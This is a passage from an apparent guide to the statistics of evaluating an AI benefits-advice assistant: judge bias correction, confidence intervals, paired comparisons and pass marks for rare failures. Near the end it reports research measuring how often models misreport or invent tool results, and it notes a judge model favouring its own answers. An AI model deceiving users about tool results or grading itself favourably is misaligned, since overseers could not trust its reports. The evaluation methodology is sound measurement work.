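Suppose the adviser finds 14 wrong replies among 400, or 3.5%. The judge flags 6.5% of the same 400 but only 5.7% of the rest. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more bad replies than the rest, so the estimate should be lowered a little. If λ is 0.46, the estimate becomes 3.5 + 0.46 × (5.7 − 6.5) = 3.1%. If the judge flags too many replies, it does so in both groups, so the subtraction removes the bias.

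The number λ controls how much weight the judge gets. The original method sets it to 1, which can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that chooses λ from the data. For the benefits assistant, with 400 human labels and 9,600 other replies, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Adviser's 400 labels alone | 0.92 points |
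| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1.23 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.97 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.46 | 0.74 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. But Lee and colleagues point out that the older correction remains valid even if the human-checked replies contain a different share of errors from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, or weights that make up for an uneven one.

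With the best λ, the 400 labels give an estimate as precise as about 620 labels would without the judge, which saves the adviser 11 hours. The real saving may be smaller, because the office has to estimate λ from a sample with only 14 wrong replies. The office can gain more precision by using the judge to choose which replies the adviser checks. If she checks 200 flagged and 200 cleared replies, and the office weights the results as it did for the skewed sample earlier, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

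### Error from the choice of judge

An office without human labels faces another source of uncertainty, since a different judge, or the same judge with differently worded instructions, would have produced a different rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) presents a method for measuring this, called "total evaluation error". It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the test item, prompt wording, temperature and judge model, the interactions between these factors, and random noise. An interaction between item and judge means, for example, that one judge is strict about a particular reply and another is lenient.

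Suppose a test uses *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repetitions. Leaving out temperature and two terms that were small in Messing's study of judges, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × judge)/(*NM*) + σ²(wording × judge)/(*VM*) + σ²(repetition)/(*NVMR*).

A larger *N* reduces only the terms that have *N* in the denominator. Suppose the error rates that different judges report for the benefits assistant typically differ from their average by 1.5 percentage points. With 400 questions and one judge, sampling contributes a standard error of 1.2 points, and the combined standard error is √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.9 points. Testing all 10,000 questions lowers it only to 1.5. Using three judges on the original 400 questions lowers it to about the same level, with 1,200 verdicts instead of 10,000.

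The usual confidence interval doesn't account for how results vary with the choice of judge, so adding more data only narrows it around one judge's results. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena data, using the average over three judges and five wordings as the target. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained that average only 78% of the time.

A safety study used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give harmful replies. Three judges scored 141 items, each a prompt and a model's response. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores, and the two interactions involving the judge accounted for another 29%. The wording of the instructions made almost no difference by itself. In this study and another on political ideology, standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones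 were about two to three times as large.

A pilot can show which of these terms matters before the office spends its budget. It might have three judges score 100 replies, mostly to urgent questions, using three wordings of the scoring guide. The office then estimates each variance, puts the estimates into the formula and compares possible designs. For AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5% and raised the cost to 120 times that of the single judge and wording.

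Messing's pilot led to a different plan for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that has an answer key and so needs no judge. About 80% of the variance came from the questions, so the plan was to add questions until none were left and then vary the wording. With larger budgets, this roughly halved the error of the standard approach, which asks each question once with one wording. Asking each question three times was worse than the standard approach. Kaplan also found that more questions helped more than a better judge would, because most of the noise in his experiments came from the models under test.

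Messing measures how consistent judges are, but judges can be consistent and still be wrong. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded his work, though the results are not favourable to the benchmark. If the office has human labels for its judge, it can correct that judge's bias directly, and what other judges would have reported matters much less.

### Can a judge replace the reviewers?

The best argument for replacing experts with AI judges is that strong judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra, although the AI judge did less well at judging whether an idea was sound. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a judge matched individual experts' choices between research reports 68% of the time,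 while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. That comparison covered only ten pairs of reports.

The benefits office's judge would pass such a test too. Its kappa against the correct verdicts is 0.59, slightly above the 0.58 between the two advisers, yet it overstates the error rate by more than half. Its errors mostly go in one direction, so agreement on individual replies doesn't guarantee a correct total. A high correlation can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a judge correlated better with people than they did with each other, but it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which widened the spread of its scores and raised the correlation.

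*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how small biases in model judges can produce a significant difference that human scores don't show. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.47). Six model judges then scored the essays, and their average agreed well with a sample of the human scores (weighted kappa of 0.66). But the judges were slightly generous to essays on one topic and slightly harsh on another, and a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). After prediction-powered correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

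These were mostly small, cheap judges, but better agreement may not remove the danger. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, presumably because even a small bias looks significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. He therefore recommends correcting the scores regardless of agreement, using at least 30 human labels for each version or group. He considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4. The office's judge falls just short, at 0.37.

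Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but they agreed less well with the humans. Feng and colleagues had three models repeat comparisons that 149 physicians had made between four medical assistants. The models usually picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), the best judge averaged 0.47 and all three combined averaged −0.07. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20, partly because it favoured its own answers. These numbers are rough because, with only four assistants, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the score by a third of a point. Newer judges may do better.

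Agreement among the physicians was modest, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five criteria. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, and any correction based on them carries over the reviewers' mistakes. For the launch decision, the office still needs advisers to check a random sample and send difficult cases to a second adviser.

Although the judge can't replace the advisers, it can help them choose which replies to check. If they checked all 570 replies it flagged, they would find 280 of the week's 350 errors in about 28 hours.

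## Measuring uncertainty, comparing versions and setting pass marks

Even when everyone agrees on which replies are wrong, the uncertainty in a test's error rate depends on what the rate is meant to describe. Suppose the advisers find 36 wrong replies to 300 urgent questions. The resulting 12% is more certain as the assistant's error rate on those 300 questions than as an estimate for all the urgent questions residents might ask.

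### These questions, or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) gives the two readings separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. The usual standard error includes variation between questions. That is right for generalized accuracy, because another 300 questions might have been harder. It makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide, because the questions stay the same and only variation between runs matters. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized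 accuracy. A supplier could then truthfully advertise that its model scored higher on a particular test, although a buyer would have no good reason to expect better results on new questions.

The office needs generalized accuracy, because residents will also ask questions that aren't in its test. In some cases, only the test questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

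Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. The simplest form sets the log-odds of a right answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, where *p* is the probability of a right answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and averaging *p* over that curve gives the generalized accuracy. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, but when they hold, it gives similar estimates with narrower intervals.

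The researchers tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were widest with the simple average, narrower when the researchers ran each question several times, and narrowest with the mixed model. Chemistry questions had particularly high estimated difficulty for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates.

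The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. Results on the table task varied more from question to question but were steadier when a model answered the same question again, which makes its failures easier to identify. For an office with one assistant, a simple average is probably enough.

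### Repeated runs and other clustered results

Because the assistant's replies vary, the office might ask it each of the 300 urgent questions five times. This produces 1,500 results, but they aren't independent, since an assistant that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The within-question correlation measures the strength of this effect as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. It equals 1 if each question always gets the same result, and 0 if the assistant is equally likely to get any question wrong.

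Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average over *n* questions with *T* runs each as

σ²(between questions)/*n* + σ²(between runs)/(*nT*).

Extra runs reduce only the part that contains *T*. If ρ is the within-question correlation, the *nT* results are equivalent to *nT*/(1 + (*T* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.6, the office's 1,500 results are equivalent to 1,500/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 441. At an error rate of 12%, the standard error is therefore 1.5 points. Treating all 1,500 results as independent would give 0.8 points.

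| Questions | Runs of each | Replies to check | Standard error, these questions | Standard error, all urgent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 300 | 50 | 15,000 | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

The mistake can change a decision. Suppose the five runs had given an average error rate of 10.5%. Treating the results as independent gives an interval from 8.9% to 12.1%, which is entirely above the office's 8% limit for urgent questions. The correct interval, from 7.6% to 13.4%, includes 8%, so the office could not tell whether the error rate was above the limit. The mistake is also easy to make. Even Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula for independent results in their advice on confidence intervals, a few paragraphs before the formula above.

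An adviser takes as long to check the answer to a repeated question as to a new one, so the office should use all its new questions before repeating any. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

The correlation of 0.6 is plausible, but the office would have to measure its own. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most models 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants with tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require searching several documents. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the correlations ranged from near zero to 0.31. If the office's correlation were 0.3, its 1,500 results would be as informative as 682 independent ones.

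The same problem arises whenever results come in groups, or clusters. If 400 enquiries come from 100 residents who wrote four messages each, and the correlation within a resident is 0.2, they are worth only 250 independent enquiries. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the usual correction. If *y*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, ȳ the average and *N* the number of items, the tester adds

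(1/*N*²) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − ȳ)(*y*ⱼ − ȳ)

to the squared standard error, where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to go wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Another way is to resample whole clusters at random many times and see how much the average changes. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this and cites earlier work in which the corrected standard errors were sometimes more than three times the usual ones.

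### When the normal approximation fails

An interval of about two standard errors either side of an estimate relies on estimates from repeated samples following a bell curve. They don't follow one when there are few questions or the error rate is close to 0% or 100%. If 20 urgent questions produce no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies certainty.

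Bowyer and colleagues checked how often such intervals contain the true value, using simulated tests in which they knew it. With 100 independent questions, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the test results to see how the estimate varies, was also unreliable in small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all error rates as equally plausible. For an observed rate *p* among *n* questions, the Wilson interval is

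[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. It can't go below zero, and it stays wide when the sample contains no errors:

| Wrong replies | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| 2 of 45 | −1.6% to 10.5% | 1.2% to 14.8% |
| 14 of 400 | 1.7% to 5.3% | 2.1% to 5.8% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. It is usually wider than necessary, though that may be acceptable in a safety test. None of these three intervals accounts for clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals of the right width.

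### What repeated runs reveal about reliability

Running each task several times adds little precision to the average score, but it can show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, whose consistency score was described earlier, ran every task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles simulated customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero.

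All the models had low consistency, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

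The researchers also deliberately made some tools fail and reworded the instructions. Most models coped well with the failing tools, but many remained sensitive to the wording. Stated confidence matched average accuracy better in newer models. On GAIA, however, it was no more useful than in older models for telling right answers from wrong ones, which an office would need to do to send doubtful replies to an adviser.

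The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. With only five runs, the consistency score is also too high. A model that solves a task half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly. This matters less when comparing models that were all run five times.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That view seems right for estimating an average error rate, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs, though the sample can be small. The office could run all 300 urgent questions once and a random 50 of them four more times, which would take an adviser an extra ten hours.

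### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose the supplier offers an update, and the office runs it on the same 900 questions it used to test the old version, 300 from each stratum. The old version got 60 wrong and the new one gets 42 wrong, a gain of 2.0 percentage points. If the office treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.09 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1, so the office couldn't rule out that the update makes no difference.

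That calculation ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. In a paired comparison, the office looks at each question in turn:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 818 | 22 | 840 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 858 | 42 | 900 |

The update fixed 40 answers and broke 22. The other 838 questions don't affect the difference, however hard or easy they were. With *b* answers fixed and *c* broken among *n* questions, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Here the gain is 2 percentage points and the standard error is 0.87, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

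McNemar's test measures how unlikely a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would be if fixes and breakages were equally likely. Its statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 17²/62 = 4.7, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03, so such a split would occur about 3% of the time. When fewer than 25 answers have changed, Chandrahas's software uses exact binomial probabilities instead. The choice of method can matter in larger samples too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions that had a *p*-value of 0.049 in one form of the test and 0.054 in another.

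The gain of 2.0 points applies to a test set with equal numbers from each stratum, so the office still has to weight it by the usage mix. Suppose the changes were distributed like this:

| Kind of question | Old version wrong | Fixed | Broken | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Person's own case | 18 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Urgent hardship | 36 | 28 | 8 | 16 |

On urgent questions, the gain is 6.7 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 10.5. But routine questions make up 70% of use, and the error rate weighted by use rises from 3.5% to 3.9%. The interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.0 points to a rise of 1.9, so the test doesn't show which version makes fewer errors in live use. The office might still accept the update, because errors on urgent questions do more harm. It could also use the new version only for urgent questions, if it can identify them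 reliably.

The update may not have caused all 22 broken answers. If the within-question correlation is 0.6, two runs of the unchanged assistant would disagree on about 25 of the 300 urgent questions. Running both versions several times on the questions whose results changed helps to separate lasting faults from chance, but the office can't use those selected questions to recalculate the overall gain.

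Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the uncertainty in a paired comparison usually came more from variation between runs than from the choice of questions. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removes much of the variation between questions but leaves the variation between runs. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results or averaging over several runs reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Repeating the whole test can therefore be more useful for comparing two versions than for measuring the error rate of one. Wang's evidence comes from tests with right-or-wrong scoring and does not account for clusters.

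### How many questions a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For a paired comparison with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, Kotawala gives the required number of questions as

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

where δ is the true difference and σ² is the variance of the differences on individual questions. For right-or-wrong scores, σ² is the share of questions on which the two versions disagree, minus δ². In the example it is 62/900 − 0.02² = 0.0685, so detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,340 questions. With 900, the power is 63%, and the office would miss such a gain more than a third of the time. Two separate samples would need about 2,090 questions each. A gain of 1 point takes about 5,400 questions even with pairing.

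Before a test, the office has to estimate the share of answers that will change, perhaps from a pilot or an earlier update. If a small test finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the update is harmless. To show that quality has not fallen, the office should decide in advance how large a fall it can tolerate, say 1 point, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger fall.

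Public rankings often use too few questions to distinguish reliably between models ranked next to each other. On one leaderboard, Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the reported size with 80% power. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect with that power, and six were too small once he treated questions on the same subject as a cluster. He also warns against taking the sample size for two separate samples from Cohen's textbook, G\*Power or R's pwr package and multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation between the two versions' scores, because this gives only about half the sample size a paired test needs.

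### Many comparisons at once

If the office compares two equally good versions on 20 separate topics, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The tester sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/*m*, 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. The tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then accepts that finding and all those with smaller *p*-values.

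Suppose comparisons on five benefits give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three, and Holm keeps two, because 0.028 is greater than 0.05/3. Holm suits a launch decision, where one false finding could have serious consequences. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which topics to investigate further.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the final report. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. The nine models form 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He had only the total scores, so he couldn't run a paired analysis, which would probably have confirmed more of the gaps.

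### Pass marks for failures that must be rare

Suppose the office wants fewer than one reply in 1,000 to contain a critical error, such as a wrong deadline for stopping an eviction. A test that finds no such errors limits how high their rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If each reply fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* replies in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be at most 5% when *p* is at the limit, so that a system which is too dangerous rarely passes. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

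*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the office needs 2,995 replies without a failure. For small *p*, the formula gives about 3/*p*, so a test of *n* cases without failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this "rule of three" in connection with medical studies in which no patient had yet suffered a particular complication.

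| Limit on the failure rate | Replies needed without a failure | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

Sampling alone becomes impractical at still lower limits. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion would take about three billion runs to test. It proposes proving mathematically that a program works for most inputs and testing only the rest. If a proof covers 98% of use, the remaining 2% can have a failure rate of up to 5% and still meet an overall limit of 0.1%. Showing this takes 59 cases instead of 2,995. Such proofs suit ordinary code better than free conversation, but the office could use one for the part of the system that calculates deadlines.

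Publicly available safety tests are often too small to detect rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test with 520 harmful requests, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1% of such requests has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through the test without giving one. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%. Kaur argues that a clean result is good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, for which testers need more probing methods. A skilled attack that nearly always works on unsafe models and seldom on safe ones can show in a few attempts whether a model is unsafe, where ordinary prompts would take thousands. But it can't measure how often residents will encounter the failure.

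### Tests that allow some failures

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If the assistant's true rate of critical errors is 0.05%, half the limit, it still has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 replies without one. The office can allow a few failures if it checks more replies. In each row below, an assistant exactly at the limit of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing:

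| Failures allowed | Replies to check | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The office has to choose the row before the test. If it starts with the first row, finds a failure and then moves to the second, the chance of passing a bad system rises above 5%.

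Wiesbrock gives two end-of-test criteria, which are rules for when a tester has checked enough cases. In the simpler one, the tester chooses *d*, the largest acceptable difference between the estimated and true failure rates, and checks at least (1.96/*d*)² × *p* cases, where *p* is the observed failure rate. The system passes if *p* is below the limit minus *d*. If the limit is 5%, the observed rate is 3.5% and *d* is 1 percentage point, the office needs at least 1,345 questions, and the assistant passes because 3.5% is below 5% − 1% = 4%.

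The other criterion controls two risks: failing a good system and passing a bad one. Let *p*₀ be the limit, *p*₁ the lower rate that the tester expects, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ the bell-curve values for the risks of failing the good system and passing the bad one. The number of cases is

*n* = (*z*₁√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))²/(*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

Wiesbrock assumes that the expected rate is half the limit, but the formula works for other values. With a 20% risk of failing a good system (*z*₁ = 0.84) and a 5% risk of passing a bad one (*z*₂ = 1.64), it gives approximately these tests:

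| What the office tests | Limit | Expected rate | Replies to check | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent questions | 8% | 4% | 234 | 11 |
| All questions | 5% | 3.5% | 1,171 | 46 |
| Critical errors | 0.1% | 0.05% | about 20,000 | 12 |

The middle row needs more replies than the first because 3.5% is close to the 5% limit. The easiest way to pass with confidence is often to improve the system until its rate is well below the limit.

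The office's original plan allowed 32 errors in 400 urgent questions, so an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 8% would pass about half the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the office should allow only 22 errors, or 5.5%. An assistant with a true rate of 4% would still pass about 94% of the time, but one with a rate of 6%, which is within the 8% limit, would fail about 60% of the time. Only a larger test can reduce that risk without letting more bad systems through.

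Wiesbrock and Großmann work through a case with a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take 0.5 percentage points, and arrive at a pass mark of at most 513 failures in 9,326 tests. Since 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time. The true rate would have to reach about 5.9% before the system was rejected 95% of the time. Anyone who adopts a published criterion like this should calculate how often it would pass a system that is just bad enough to reject.

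A system may have to meet several limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% between them when all the resulting bounds have to hold at once. With two limits, each gets 2.5%, and the number of failure-free cases needed to test a 0.1% limit rises from 2,995 to 3,688. The office doesn't need this correction if it is only deciding whether to launch and the assistant has to pass every test. An assistant that exceeds the urgent limit would have to pass the urgent test to launch, and its chance of doing that is already at most 5%.

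### What breaks the guarantee

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. If a tester writes ten variants of each of 300 templates, and all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the 3,000 questions amount to only 300 independent cases. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 1%, not 0.1%. The same applies if the tester runs 300 questions ten times each and each question always gives the same result.

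The cases must also be a random sample of real use, or the tester must weight them to match it. A tester who finds no failures on 2,995 routine questions learns almost nothing about how the system handles eviction deadlines. The limit applies to the unit the tester sampled, such as a single reply. If one reply in 1,000 contains a critical error and errors are independent, about 1% of ten-reply conversations will contain one. For multi-step agents, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that a test without failures puts an upper limit on the risk of the whole task only if the tester also has a model of how failures affect the task.

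Scoring matters just as much, because a failure that nobody notices counts as a success. If reviewers or a model judge catch only 80% of critical errors, the office needs 3,744 replies with no detected critical errors instead of 2,995. The scoring guide, the judge and the judge's instructions also have to stay the same.

The system has to stay the same as well, and it has to behave in the test as it does with residents.

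Repeating the test also weakens the guarantee. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Checking live results repeatedly causes the same problem unless the stopping rule allows for it. After fixing a failure, the office should therefore start again with new questions and count the earlier attempt.

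## Rehearsing deployment with recorded and live inputs

Even a large random sample of real questions gives a misleading error rate if the assistant being tested differs slightly from the one residents will use. The office therefore has to rehearse deployment with the exact configuration it plans to release. It can do this with a replay, which runs the new version on recorded inputs from real use, or with a shadow run, already part of its plan, which uses live inputs but keeps the outputs hidden.

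### One model, two interfaces

Software usually connects to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other programs. Testers like APIs because sending thousands of questions through them is easy. Most people instead use a chat website, where the company running the site adds its own instructions, search tool and filters.

In a comparison published in August, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the ChatGPT website. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times through each interface, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. These are the shares of right answers:

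| Test | API, no search | Chat, no search | API, search | Chat, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench it also reversed the ranking of the interfaces, so a tester couldn't predict the chat score by subtracting a fixed amount from the API score. The differences between interfaces on BBQ were small enough to be due to chance.

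Other differences were larger. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both interfaces' answers. On SafetyBench without search, 39% of the API's responses gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the chat responses. Repeated runs on the same interface also varied, but responses from different interfaces disagreed more often.

The experiment covers one company's model in one week, with logged-out users. Encarnación and colleagues deliberately left each interface as users find it, so they can't tell whether the instructions, the search tool or something else caused a difference. For a buyer, the total difference matters more than its cause. The benefits assistant reaches its model through the API, so staff who try benefit questions on the supplier's public website are testing a different product.

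The safest arrangement is to send test questions through the same software that handles residents' questions and change only where the reply goes. The office should also record the model version, instructions, temperature, search settings, filters and database version for every run. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a change in results came from the model or the setup.

### How to run a replay

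Suppose the office wants to replay last month's questions with an updated assistant. The procedure is:

1. Draw messages at random from the log.
2. For each message, restore what the assistant had at that moment, including the earlier conversation, the date and the benefit rules.
3. Delete the old reply and everything after it.
4. Let the new version write the next reply under the settings planned for release, but block real actions such as submitting a form.
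5. Run the current version on the same messages, and have reviewers score both sets of replies without knowing which is which.

Running the current version again, even though the log already contains its replies, checks the replay itself. If the current version gets 3.5% of replies wrong in live use and 6% wrong in the replay, something in the replay doesn't match the live service. Rerunning it also keeps the comparison between the current and new versions fair when rules have changed. If the rent ceiling rose on 1 April, the office can give both versions the March rules, which isolates the effect of the new version, or the April rules, which is closer to what residents will get next.

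Replays are less reliable for long conversations because the resident's later messages respond to the current version of the assistant. Suppose the current version asked whether she has a lodger, and the new version wouldn't have. The recorded conversation already contains her answer, so the new version gets credit for using a fact it wouldn't have collected. Replaying only opening messages avoids this but leaves out most of the difficult cases. The office could report results for opening and later messages separately, and test the new version in whole conversations with people.

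### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published replay comes from OpenAI. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
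2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the live one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

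The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

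A model judge, GPT-5 Thinking, graded all replies before and after release, so the forecasts predict how often the judge will flag replies. False alarms can distort these low rates even more than they distort those of the benefits assistant. If the judge wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 replies, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 looks about twice as high.

Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 give an idea of the range. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

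| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
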